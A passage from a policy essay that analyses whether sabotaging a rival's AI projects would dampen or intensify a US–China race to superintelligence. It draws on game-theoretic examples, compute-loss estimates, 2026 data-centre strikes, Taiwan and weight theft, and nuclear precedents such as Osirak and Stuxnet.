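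More money and tighter security wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect extreme measures, such as intense surveillance of staff and cutting computers off from outside networks, to be costly and to put off talented researchers. Moving the work into a few secure sites would also let a single attack do more damage. Secrecy might fail anyway, as it did when the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. In the earlier illustration, *p* could therefore stay below 1 while *r* rose, making the project slower than before but more hazardous at any given pace.

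A country can also harden its AI infrastructure without racing. Mazarr proposes that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its infrastructure while formally promising not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient American AI industry to deter conflict without disrupting technological progress. Both proposals come from RAND and treat resilience as a way to reduce tension. For an attack to produce a harder race, the victim has to combine hardening with concealment and a sprint, and lose interest in reassuring the other side. An attack makes that combination more likely, but a government could still choose to harden while offering reassurance.

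### Why rivals would expect the worst

Katzke and Futerman explain why the next step could be another attack. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a military advantage large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival. Without defending these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman conclude that if they are true, a rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might risk war to stop it. Anyone who thinks the race is necessary should therefore expect it to provoke an attack.

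The rival might believe that a limited cyber or conventional attack would destroy the American lead without setting off full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think that having such non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think the same options give frightened states a way to avoid preventive war. Both could be right if attacks became more frequent but less severe on average. Whether that would make the world safer depends on how often small attacks lead to large ones.

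Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which the United States could race without a significant risk of great-power war. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, the United States might mislead them about its progress, or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that an attack wasn't worth the risk.

After an attack, the rival can no longer be unaware of the victim's AI project. The victim will probably try secrecy, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a large project could stay hidden, because its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff would reveal it. The race would then be close, and the rival would expect a fair chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman warn that such a race would absorb almost all AI resources and leave no spare time for safety, whereas proponents of the damping view welcome a smaller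 lead.

If spies can get into a secret project, rivals can steal its results and keep pace, but if they can't, rivals may feel they have to attack. Tightening security after an attack therefore reduces the risk of theft but raises the risk of another attack. States in this position would also have reason to understate their progress through disinformation, as AI Frontiers points out, so rivals would have little reason to believe even an honest statement that a project was harmless. Rehman and colleagues feared that such intense mutual suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

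Katzke and Futerman themselves are more hopeful, because they don't think a race is inevitable. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would most like both to hold back but would rather race than hold back alone. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, an open race is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. If *t* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when 10*t* > 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or when *t* is above about 11%. The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome, whereas in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game any doubt about the rival favoured racing.

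An attack would make mutual restraint harder to achieve. The victim would think its rival less likely to hold back, and might also see less value in a truce that the rival could use to prepare another strike. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the victim would need to think its rival more than 50% likely to hold back, soon after that rival had attacked it. The attacker could make restraint more likely by halting its own AI work at the same time and letting the victim verify the halt. Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

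### Safety work and outside scrutiny

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues grouped the dangers of an AI race into three kinds: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They consider loss of control potentially the worst, and think racing makes it more likely by taking time and money away from safety research. Racing also makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

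Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a frightened government might accept this. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of the superintelligence they are about to build. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they think would be just as bad as losing control of their own, whether or not China controlled it. They will therefore go ahead. If an attack persuaded them that the chance of China succeeding was 40%, the same reasoning would justify accepting almost a 40% chance of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warned, when they proposed MAIM, that officials who would rather risk catastrophe than fall behind could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

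Some people argue that a race can leave more room for safety if one side is well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American administration would choose to do so. An attack would also make the idea less practical, because a damaged project would have a smaller lead.

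A state takeover would also remove some outside checks. Katzke and Futerman fear that a secret project would give extraordinary power to a company, a project leader or a part of the national security establishment, with little chance for courts, legislators or the public to object. They argue that an American victory won this way might not preserve the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

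The effect on safety is less certain than the effect on scrutiny. A single state project would end the competition that pushes companies to cut corners. A government could impose safety rules on it and protect dangerous models from theft better than companies do now. Rivals could still cooperate in some ways despite the secrecy. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because no state gains from a rival losing control of its arsenal. They think the same holds for AI, and that rivals would probably adopt a good alignment method if one were shared. Whether a merged project was safer would depend mostly on how far its leaders thought they were behind their rivals.

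### Whether the race needs an attack

An attack's effect includes only changes that wouldn't have happened without it. If governments were going to take over AI development, keep it secret and race anyway, the attack's effect would be small, however bad the result.

Some of the pressure for a state-led race arose without a Chinese strike. Katzke and Futerman note in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top recommendation in 2024. Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies plan to automate their own research.

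But Rendall and colleagues don't think a true race has begun. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's public statements and behaviour don't clearly show an attempt to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, including for Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. They also cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues worry that China might start racing if it came to believe this story. An attack would give both governments much better evidence of a race than they have now.

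Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a secret state project within the next year is 15% without an attack and 60% after one. The attack would then add 45 percentage points. If the chance without an attack were already 50%, it would add only 10. The evidence from Rendall and colleagues suggests that this baseline is still fairly low, so an attack could make a large difference. An attack could also matter by bringing forward a project that the government would have created eventually. A project that begins a year early could run through most of an 18-month takeoff.

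In defending MAIM against the amplifying view, Hendrycks and Khoja blame races to superintelligence in general, as they do for premature attacks. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression, not sabotage in response to it. They agree with their critics that a secret, heavily hardened race would be disastrous, and they offer MAIM's red lines and inspections as a way to avoid one.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would create the rivalry, but a weaker one to the claim that an actual attack would make the rivalry worse, because that depends on what the victim would otherwise have done. It also raises a problem for MAIM, whose threats depend on data centres being exposed. If states will hide and harden their projects whatever happens, MAIM will lose those targets. If states would otherwise leave their data centres exposed, an attack is one of the most likely reasons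 for them to start hiding and hardening them.

Threats alone could have some of the same effect. Mazarr thinks that strategies of brinkmanship and threatened disruption risk encouraging secrecy and arms racing, and a government might well begin hiding its projects before any attack. One reply from MAIM's side, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that states could agree to stay vulnerable to each other by keeping their computing power in a few large, visible places, telling each other what they were using it for and not hardening it against attack. They would have to agree to this while they still trusted each other enough to leave their most valuable projects exposed.

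## How much progress a shock removes, from whom, and for how long

Both sides of the argument assume that an attack sets back its victim's AI progress substantially. If the leader loses only two weeks, the rival has no more reason to relax than before, and the leader's government may still want revenge, whereas a year's delay could put the rival in front. The length of the delay depends on what the attack destroys and how quickly the victim can replace it, and the effect on the race depends on which side is attacked.

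### What an attack can destroy

AI developers need chips, the buildings and electricity to run them, factories that make more chips, and skilled researchers. An attack can take away any of these, and can also interrupt a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model.

Existing models are much harder to destroy, because a developer can store a copy of their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) at another site. It can also resume an interrupted training run from the last saved copy. Methods that researchers have published or remember survive too, as do any data centres the attacker missed. The victim therefore usually keeps the AI it has but improves it more slowly.

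The size of the slowdown depends partly on how the victim uses its remaining chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that developers use for experiments, for training, and for inference, which means running finished models, including those that help with research. A shortage of any of these can hold up progress, but a developer can move chips to the most urgent use. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the research group Epoch AI thinks that if total compute grew more slowly, leading developers could still expand training at the usual rate for another year or two by giving it a larger share. A developer that had lost chips in an attack could also give training a larger share, or take chips away from paying customers.

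### The attacks on data centres in 2026

In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire-fighting caused water damage. Six months later, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. But most customers had set up again in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

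In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. One was the 63-megawatt Kaluga site, which covers 1.4 million square feet according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Ukraine also struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The sites hit that month held about 11% of the country's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 11 November most services were running again, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had restored access to 97% of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the rest.

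A direct hit from a larger weapon can damage a data centre beyond repair. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a Ukrainian data centre owned by the telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations there (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

In the Gulf and in Russia, services came back much sooner than the buildings did, because customers could move to other sites. AI developers can move their work only if they have spare chips elsewhere. Losing 11% of its compute for six months would set a developer back about 20 days, even if progress slowed in proportion to the loss. Russia's AI developers may have lost more than that. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin points out that the three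 Yandex sites housed supercomputers built with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace. A strike that only briefly disrupts a country's cloud services could therefore set back its AI work for years.

None of the attackers was trying to slow a race to advanced AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, and Martin describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Martin expects the strikes on Russia to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is so far behind. The attacks are good evidence about damage and repair, but they provide little evidence about how a leading AI power would react to an attack on its most important project.

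The attacks may also have changed where companies build. The planned Stargate campus in the Emirates, which Iran has explicitly threatened, is reportedly under review. If its investors built in a safer country instead, the attacks would have moved some compute without reducing the world's total for long.

### How long it takes to replace what was lost

Epoch AI estimates how long developers normally wait for new compute.

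| What they need | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| Chips for a data centre that already exists | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Other estimates are less certain. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), uses 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. A determined owner can also build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

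Much of the normal wait for a new data centre is for permits and power rather than chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) finds that projects can wait a long time for permits and grid connections, and that how soon a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A bombed site that still has its permits and grid connection could skip those queues, so rebuilding there may be quicker than building on a new site. Destroying the power supply as well would remove that advantage.

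In an 18-month takeoff, a developer might replace a lost shipment of chips before AI had advanced much further, but a new chip factory would open years after the takeoff had ended. An attack on a data centre would therefore set its developer back only temporarily if it could still buy chips, while an attack on chip factories would slow everyone who depends on them for the rest of the takeoff.

Chinese developers' progress is some evidence of how well a laboratory can cope with a poor supply of chips. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. One way to keep up is to train efficiently. By Epoch AI's figures, the training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was small enough for a company to do on rented cloud computers. But Chinese developers have never had to cope with a sudden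 loss of chips. They kept the chips they already owned, the United States loosened its controls several times, and they could learn from published American research.

That last advantage is large, because matching an existing model takes much less compute than building the first of its kind. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model in about seven months. The estimate is rough because it rests partly on a subjective weighting of different capability levels. Algorithms improve far more slowly at the frontier, at about 3.5-fold a year according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

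### How much slower progress becomes with less compute

No leading AI laboratory has suffered a sudden loss of compute, so nobody has measured the effect of one. Existing estimates come from years when compute grew steadily and from models of disrupted growth.

Whitfill and colleagues looked at the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a software task AI agents can complete, judged by how long it would take a person. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. To explain this, they assume that capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms, and that the algorithms improve like this:

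growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*ᵃ ÷ *A*ᵇ

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *E* is the compute used for experiments, *a* is how much extra experiments help, and *b* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. So if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast. To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varied but the algorithms did not. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to what their mathematical model requires, but two families are not much evidence, and they don't treat the result as decisive.

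Whitfill and colleagues then applied the result to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They projected that AI able to complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that AI able to complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. A long restriction on chip supply could therefore delay AI by years, even if nobody lost any chips they already had.

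Their model assumes that experiments are the bottleneck and that extra research labour, human or artificial, can't make up for missing compute. This rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which is what worries many analysts most. Other research leaves it open. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI laboratories can substitute research labour for compute, and gets opposite answers from two reasonable models. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a laboratory could make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two become strong complements, and more labour helps very little. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence on compute mixed, but describes a software-driven explosion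 as consistent with what is known.

An attack that deprives a laboratory of chips may slow it more during a takeoff than the same attack would today. A laboratory staffed by people can lose half its chips and keep all its staff, who could use their labor to make up for some of the loss. Once AI does most of the research, the researchers run on chips too, so the laboratory would lose some of them along with some of its experiments and have less labor to substitute for the lost chips.

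Simulations with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model suggest that a developer that permanently lost 90% of its research compute would take about six times as long to get through the takeoff, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. If pace varies with compute raised to some power, these estimates imply a power of about 0.78, with a range of 0.54 to 0.90. A power of 1 would mean that halving compute halves the pace.

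The timing of an attack matters as much as its size. One set of simulations, which uses the same project's estimates of software progress, models strikes that cut the leading developer's present and future compute by 90% and also damage the chip supply chain. In these simulations, an early strike delays superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but a strike just before the final training run would have finished delays it by only about six months, because little progress is left to prevent. This gives a rival one more reason not to wait for unmistakable evidence.

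### What the loss does to the lead

Suppose, for illustration, that one developer is 6 months ahead of another and an attack halves the leader's compute for 12 months. If pace varies with the square root of compute, the leader works at 71% of its normal pace and makes 8.5 months of progress in those 12 months. It loses 3.5 months, which cuts its lead to 2.5 months. If pace varies in proportion to compute, it loses 6 months and the lead vanishes. If pace varies with compute to the power 0.78, the central value from the AI Futures simulations, it loses 5 months and keeps a lead of 1 month.

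The same blow has a very different effect if it falls on somebody else.

| Who loses half its compute for 12 months | Lead afterwards, square-root case | Lead afterwards, proportional case |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 2.5 months | None |
| The follower | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| Both | 6 months | 6 months |

An attack on the follower concentrates power in the leader without slowing the frontier. An attack that halves both sides' compute slows the takeoff and leaves the lead unchanged, which is the outcome closest to what proponents of damping want. But attacks rarely destroy the same share of each side's compute. If the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 4, and each loses 2, the leader keeps 80% and the follower only half. In the square-root case, the lead grows from 6 months to about 8.2. Strikes that destroy equal amounts of compute would thus tend to favour whichever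 side had more to begin with.

These figures assume that the victim gets no new chips for a year. If the attack leaves the supply of chips intact, the damage fades quickly, because a fast-growing developer soon owns far more than it lost. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and the leader loses half its chips at once but still receives every planned shipment, after a year it has 88% of the compute it would have had. It loses about 1.8 months in the square-root case and 3.2 months in the proportional case, so a six-month lead shrinks to 4.2 or 2.8 months. To remove the whole lead, an attacker would probably have to interrupt the supply of new chips as well as destroy existing ones.

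A leader hit by a shock may end up further ahead than the table suggests, for two reasons. In the equation used by Whitfill and colleagues, the ideas that the leader failed to find during the shock are easier to find than later ones, so once its compute returns it progresses faster than it otherwise would have. The follower may also slow down when the leader does, if it relies on the leader's ideas as heavily as Gan assumes.

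On the other hand, a lead of a few months matters more late in a takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress takes about three months, so a lead of 2.5 months would cover most of that half. Even if a strike cut a lead from 6 months to 2.5, the follower could still face a rival with vastly better AI.

### When gaps close and when they grow

The aftermath of the attack also depends on whether gaps between rivals tend to shrink or widen by themselves. Sytsma's RAND report models two economies that use advanced AI to compete. The leader is ahead in how good its AI is, how widely it uses AI, and how much hardware it has to run it on. Each gap might close by itself as knowledge spreads and the follower invests. But the gaps also widen each other, because wider use produces experience that improves the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

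Sytsma calls a lead that grows through this kind of feedback a decisive economic advantage. Let *T* and *D* be the rates at which the technology gap and the deployment gap would close if nothing else were going on. Let *L* be how strongly wider use improves the technology, and *U* how strongly better technology leads to wider use. While both economies have enough hardware, the gaps close only if

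*T* + *D* > 0 and *T* × *D* > *L* × *U*

In one of Sytsma's examples, *T* and *D* are both 0.25 a year, *L* is 0.05 and *U* is 0.1. The gaps close because *TD* (0.0625) is greater than *LU* (0.005). In another, *T* and *D* are 0.2 and *L* and *U* are 0.9, and the gaps grow because *TD* (0.04) is much less than *LU* (0.81). The second example has no intelligence explosion, and technology spreads quite fast, but the leader learns from using its AI faster than the follower can copy it. In an intelligence explosion, *T* is negative because better AI makes it easier to build even better AI, and the gap then grows even if deployment adds nothing to it.

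When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like, and the gaps close under a different condition, when *T* × (*H* − *M*) is greater than *L* × *M*. Here *H* is the rate at which a hardware gap would close and *M* is how strongly extra income feeds into new hardware. Sytsma's example of a stable rivalry has *T*, *D* and *H* at 0.15, *L* at 0.2, *U* at 0.4 and *M* at 0.05. The gaps close in this example because 0.015 is greater than 0.010, but the same rivalry would be unstable with plentiful hardware, because 0.0225 is less than 0.08. A shock that left the leader short of chips could therefore turn a growing lead into a shrinking one, at least until the chips came back. But scarcity can also protect the leader, because the follower may never afford to catch up if the leader reinvests its extra income in hardware fast enough.

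A single strike changes the size of the gap more reliably than it changes these rates. In an economy where gaps close, the strike speeds up a narrowing that would have happened anyway, though perhaps too slowly to matter. In one of Sytsma's examples, the technology gap halves every five years, so it would still be 81% of its original size after an 18-month takeoff. In an economy where gaps grow, a strike that leaves the leader slightly ahead only delays the growth of its lead. If the technology gap grew by itself at 0.5 a year, the top of Sytsma's range, a lead cut from 6 months to 2.5 would be back to its old size in about 21 months. A strike that put the follower in front would matter much more, because the follower's lead would then grow by itself. But the two governments would only have switched positions, and the total danger might be much the same.

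Sytsma simulated restrictions that slow the leader's research and hardware supply for the rest of a 20-year period, starting when its income reaches five times the follower's, and measured how often they kept that lead from growing to 100-fold. Without an intelligence explosion, medium-strength restrictions prevented a 100-fold lead in 67.5% of the cases where it would otherwise have happened. With one, they prevented it in only 6.2%, and delayed it by less than a year on average in the rest. Even strong restrictions that began earlier prevented it only about a quarter of the time during an intelligence explosion. A one-off attack would presumably do less than lasting restrictions, so stopping a recursion after it has opened a large lead looks difficult.

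The gaps closed in only about 20% of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. But Sytsma drew the settings evenly from wide ranges, and 62.5% of the range for *T* implies an intelligence explosion. The high share of runaway leads mostly reflects that choice of ranges, so it isn't an estimate of how likely they are. The model also leaves out alignment failures and loss of control, and it measures economic size over decades, whereas a government in a crisis would be thinking about the next few months.

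### A war over Taiwan

Almost everyone depends on Taiwan for advanced chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC handles nearly all leading-edge chip manufacturing, according to Epoch AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict there would almost certainly slow AI progress, and cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, which is longer than the 18-month takeoff in Gan's scenario.

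A war that cut off chips from Taiwan would affect American and Chinese AI developers unequally. Both would keep the chips they already had, and American companies have many more of them. But American companies also depend on a steady flow of new chips from Taiwan, whereas export controls have already pushed China to rely more on its own factories. In an invented example, the leader has 10 units of compute and adds 10 a year from Taiwan, while the follower has 2 and adds 2 a year from factories at home. Without a war, the leader would still have five times as much compute as the follower after 20 months. If the Taiwanese supply stopped, the leader would have 10 units and the follower 5.3, a ratio of 1.9. China's own factories could also suffer in a war, but the example shows how a shock can narrow the gap without destroying anything in either country, and why the leader would have more to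 lose the longer it lasted.

A narrower gap probably wouldn't calm the rivalry, because the country with the most to gain from cutting off the supply might also be the one that caused the war. If China captured Taiwan's factories in working order, it could gain the supply that American companies had lost, which would do more than narrow the gap. If the factories didn't survive, both countries would have to build their own, and a government that had relied on Taiwan would have a strong reason to start.

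A distant war can also affect compute unevenly. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 raised electricity prices in much of Europe and Asia, but not in the United States, which produces more natural gas than it uses. American data centres therefore kept their cheap power, but they still depended on Asian factories, which make most AI chips and whose power had become more expensive.

### Stolen weights

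A follower that steals a copy of the leader's newest weights narrows the lead immediately without destroying anything, and the leader may not know it happened.

A thief still needs compute to run the stolen model and improve it. If the follower steals the leader's newest model but has only half the leader's compute, it draws level at first and is 3.5 months behind after a year, assuming the square-root case and no spread of ideas between them. With a tenth of the compute, it is about 8.2 months behind after a year, more than the 6 months it trailed by before the theft. Theft therefore helps most when the thief already has plenty of chips. A country short of chips would have to steal repeatedly to stay close.

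Stealing a model would save the follower less if the follower was about to catch up anyway. Going by MIRI's estimate, the training compute needed to match the leader's current model falls almost eightfold in six months. A follower six months behind could therefore soon build something similar if it had the chips and the skill. The theft would save it those months and the expense of training. But six months could be a third of a fast takeoff.

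Theft can also undo part of the effect of a strike on the follower. A country whose data centres had been bombed could steal a better model than the one it lost and run it on its remaining chips. It would not regain its research capacity, but it could use the leader's current AI for cyberattacks, weapons design or further theft. A leader that bombed its rival to preserve its lead would therefore also have to protect its own weights, which gives it a reason to tighten security even if nobody has attacked it yet.

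## What attacks on nuclear programmes did to them

No state is known to have bombed or sabotaged a rival's AI project to keep it from getting ahead. The closest precedent is attacks on rivals' nuclear facilities, which states have carried out more than a dozen times since 1941. Historians know a good deal about how some of the targets responded, and both sides of the argument cite this record. MAIM's proponents, who use Iran as an analogy, can point out that neither Iraq nor Syria ever got the bomb, and their critics that Iraq responded to an air strike by hiding its programme and making it much bigger.

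### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. According to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979 that damaged the reactor's cores, and they may have murdered three engineers who worked for the programme. The project continued, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had ever run.

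The time Iraq lost depends on how soon the reactor could have produced a bomb, and the estimates Reiter collected differ eightfold. The most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and Iraq might have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
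| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Israel, which attacked the reactor, had the most alarming of these estimates. The figures all assume that Iraq could have taken the plutonium without anyone noticing, which Reiter doubts. French technicians worked at the site constantly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, planned frequent inspections. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

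*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the strike on the Osirak reactor set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Braut-Hegghammer, Belfer Center, 2011) argued that Iraq had never meant to make bomb plutonium at Osirak and wanted the experience in case it later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors didn't monitor.

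Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, who went on to run the programme. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors would confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, and to give new buildings walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing.

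The strike did not cause all of this growth. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Reiter writes that the Iranian revolution had already made Saddam keener on a bomb. In December 1979 Saddam had ordered his scientists to build one, so Reiter thinks it is probably an overstatement to say that the weapons programme began only after the attack. Iraq may have had the ambition before 1981 but not an organised effort. USC Dornsife quotes Braut-Hegghammer's study as calling the earlier work "both directionless and disorganized". Saddam explained to Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel.

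The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes an early classified assessment in which State Department officials judged that the bombing may have set back Iraq's nuclear programme but may also have done more harm than good. They correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

Defenders of the strike argue that it bought enough time. Iraq had no bomb when an American-led coalition attacked it in 1991, and inspections and sanctions then stopped it from building one. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best argued, thinks the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which created problems its engineers couldn't solve. Ford (2004), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, also defends strikes mainly as a way to buy time, but accepts that the raid strengthened Saddam's desire for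 a bomb and expects later strikes to work less well because governments have learned to disperse and harden their sites.

Reiter replies that the reactor would have produced little plutonium under inspection, so Iraq lost little when Israel destroyed it. Iraq would also have had no working bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not attacked, because it had not solved problems in weapon design. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium, and Jafar expected to have enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

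Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor probably slowed Iraq for some years, because Iraq had to start again with a harder method. But by the end of the decade Iraq had a larger programme that inspectors couldn't see. The delay was long enough to keep Iraq from getting a bomb only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have counted on when it struck.

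### When strikes delayed a programme

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had each delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. The peacetime strikes caused modest delays. The wartime strikes caused less delay, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were.

The peacetime result rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both targets had concentrated their work at one known site and depended heavily on foreign help. France refused to rebuild Osirak, Iraq's reactor, which may have mattered as much as the bombing. The CIA's Duelfer Report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), attributes Iraq's shift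 to secret enrichment to both the loss of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it.

In the successful cases, the attacker also struck long before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because early strikes are also the hardest to justify under international law. Early red lines for AI would likewise be harder to justify than later ones.

Israel's strike on Syria is the clearest success. Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that the strike heavily damaged the plant and that Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few leaders condemned the raid. There is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that very hard. Israel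 didn't officially admit to the strike until 2018, which may have made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief offers a plausible hypothesis for why Syria and Iraq behaved so differently. It proposes that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with very little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find a supplier. For a state partway to producing its own nuclear fuel, a strike makes a bomb more expensive but also more attractive. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have a strong stake in the programme, so a strike may speed it up. Later strikes on Iran have tested this hypothesis.

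### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010, is the best-known example of the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on. In 2012, David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration had internally estimated a delay of 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted that it was so long, because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. A shorter delay fits the limited physical damage better, and the American estimate came from the government that had ordered the sabotage.

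Unlike the air strikes on Iraq, the worm didn't make outsiders lose sight of the programme, and IAEA inspectors kept visiting Natanz and counting its centrifuges. Iran kept adding machines, but in 2015 it accepted strict limits and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. MAIM's proponents hope for roughly this sequence, in which sabotage delays a programme long enough for states to reach a verified agreement. Sanctions probably did much more than the worm to get Iran to negotiate, though, and the United States left the agreement in 2018.

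### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran again. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

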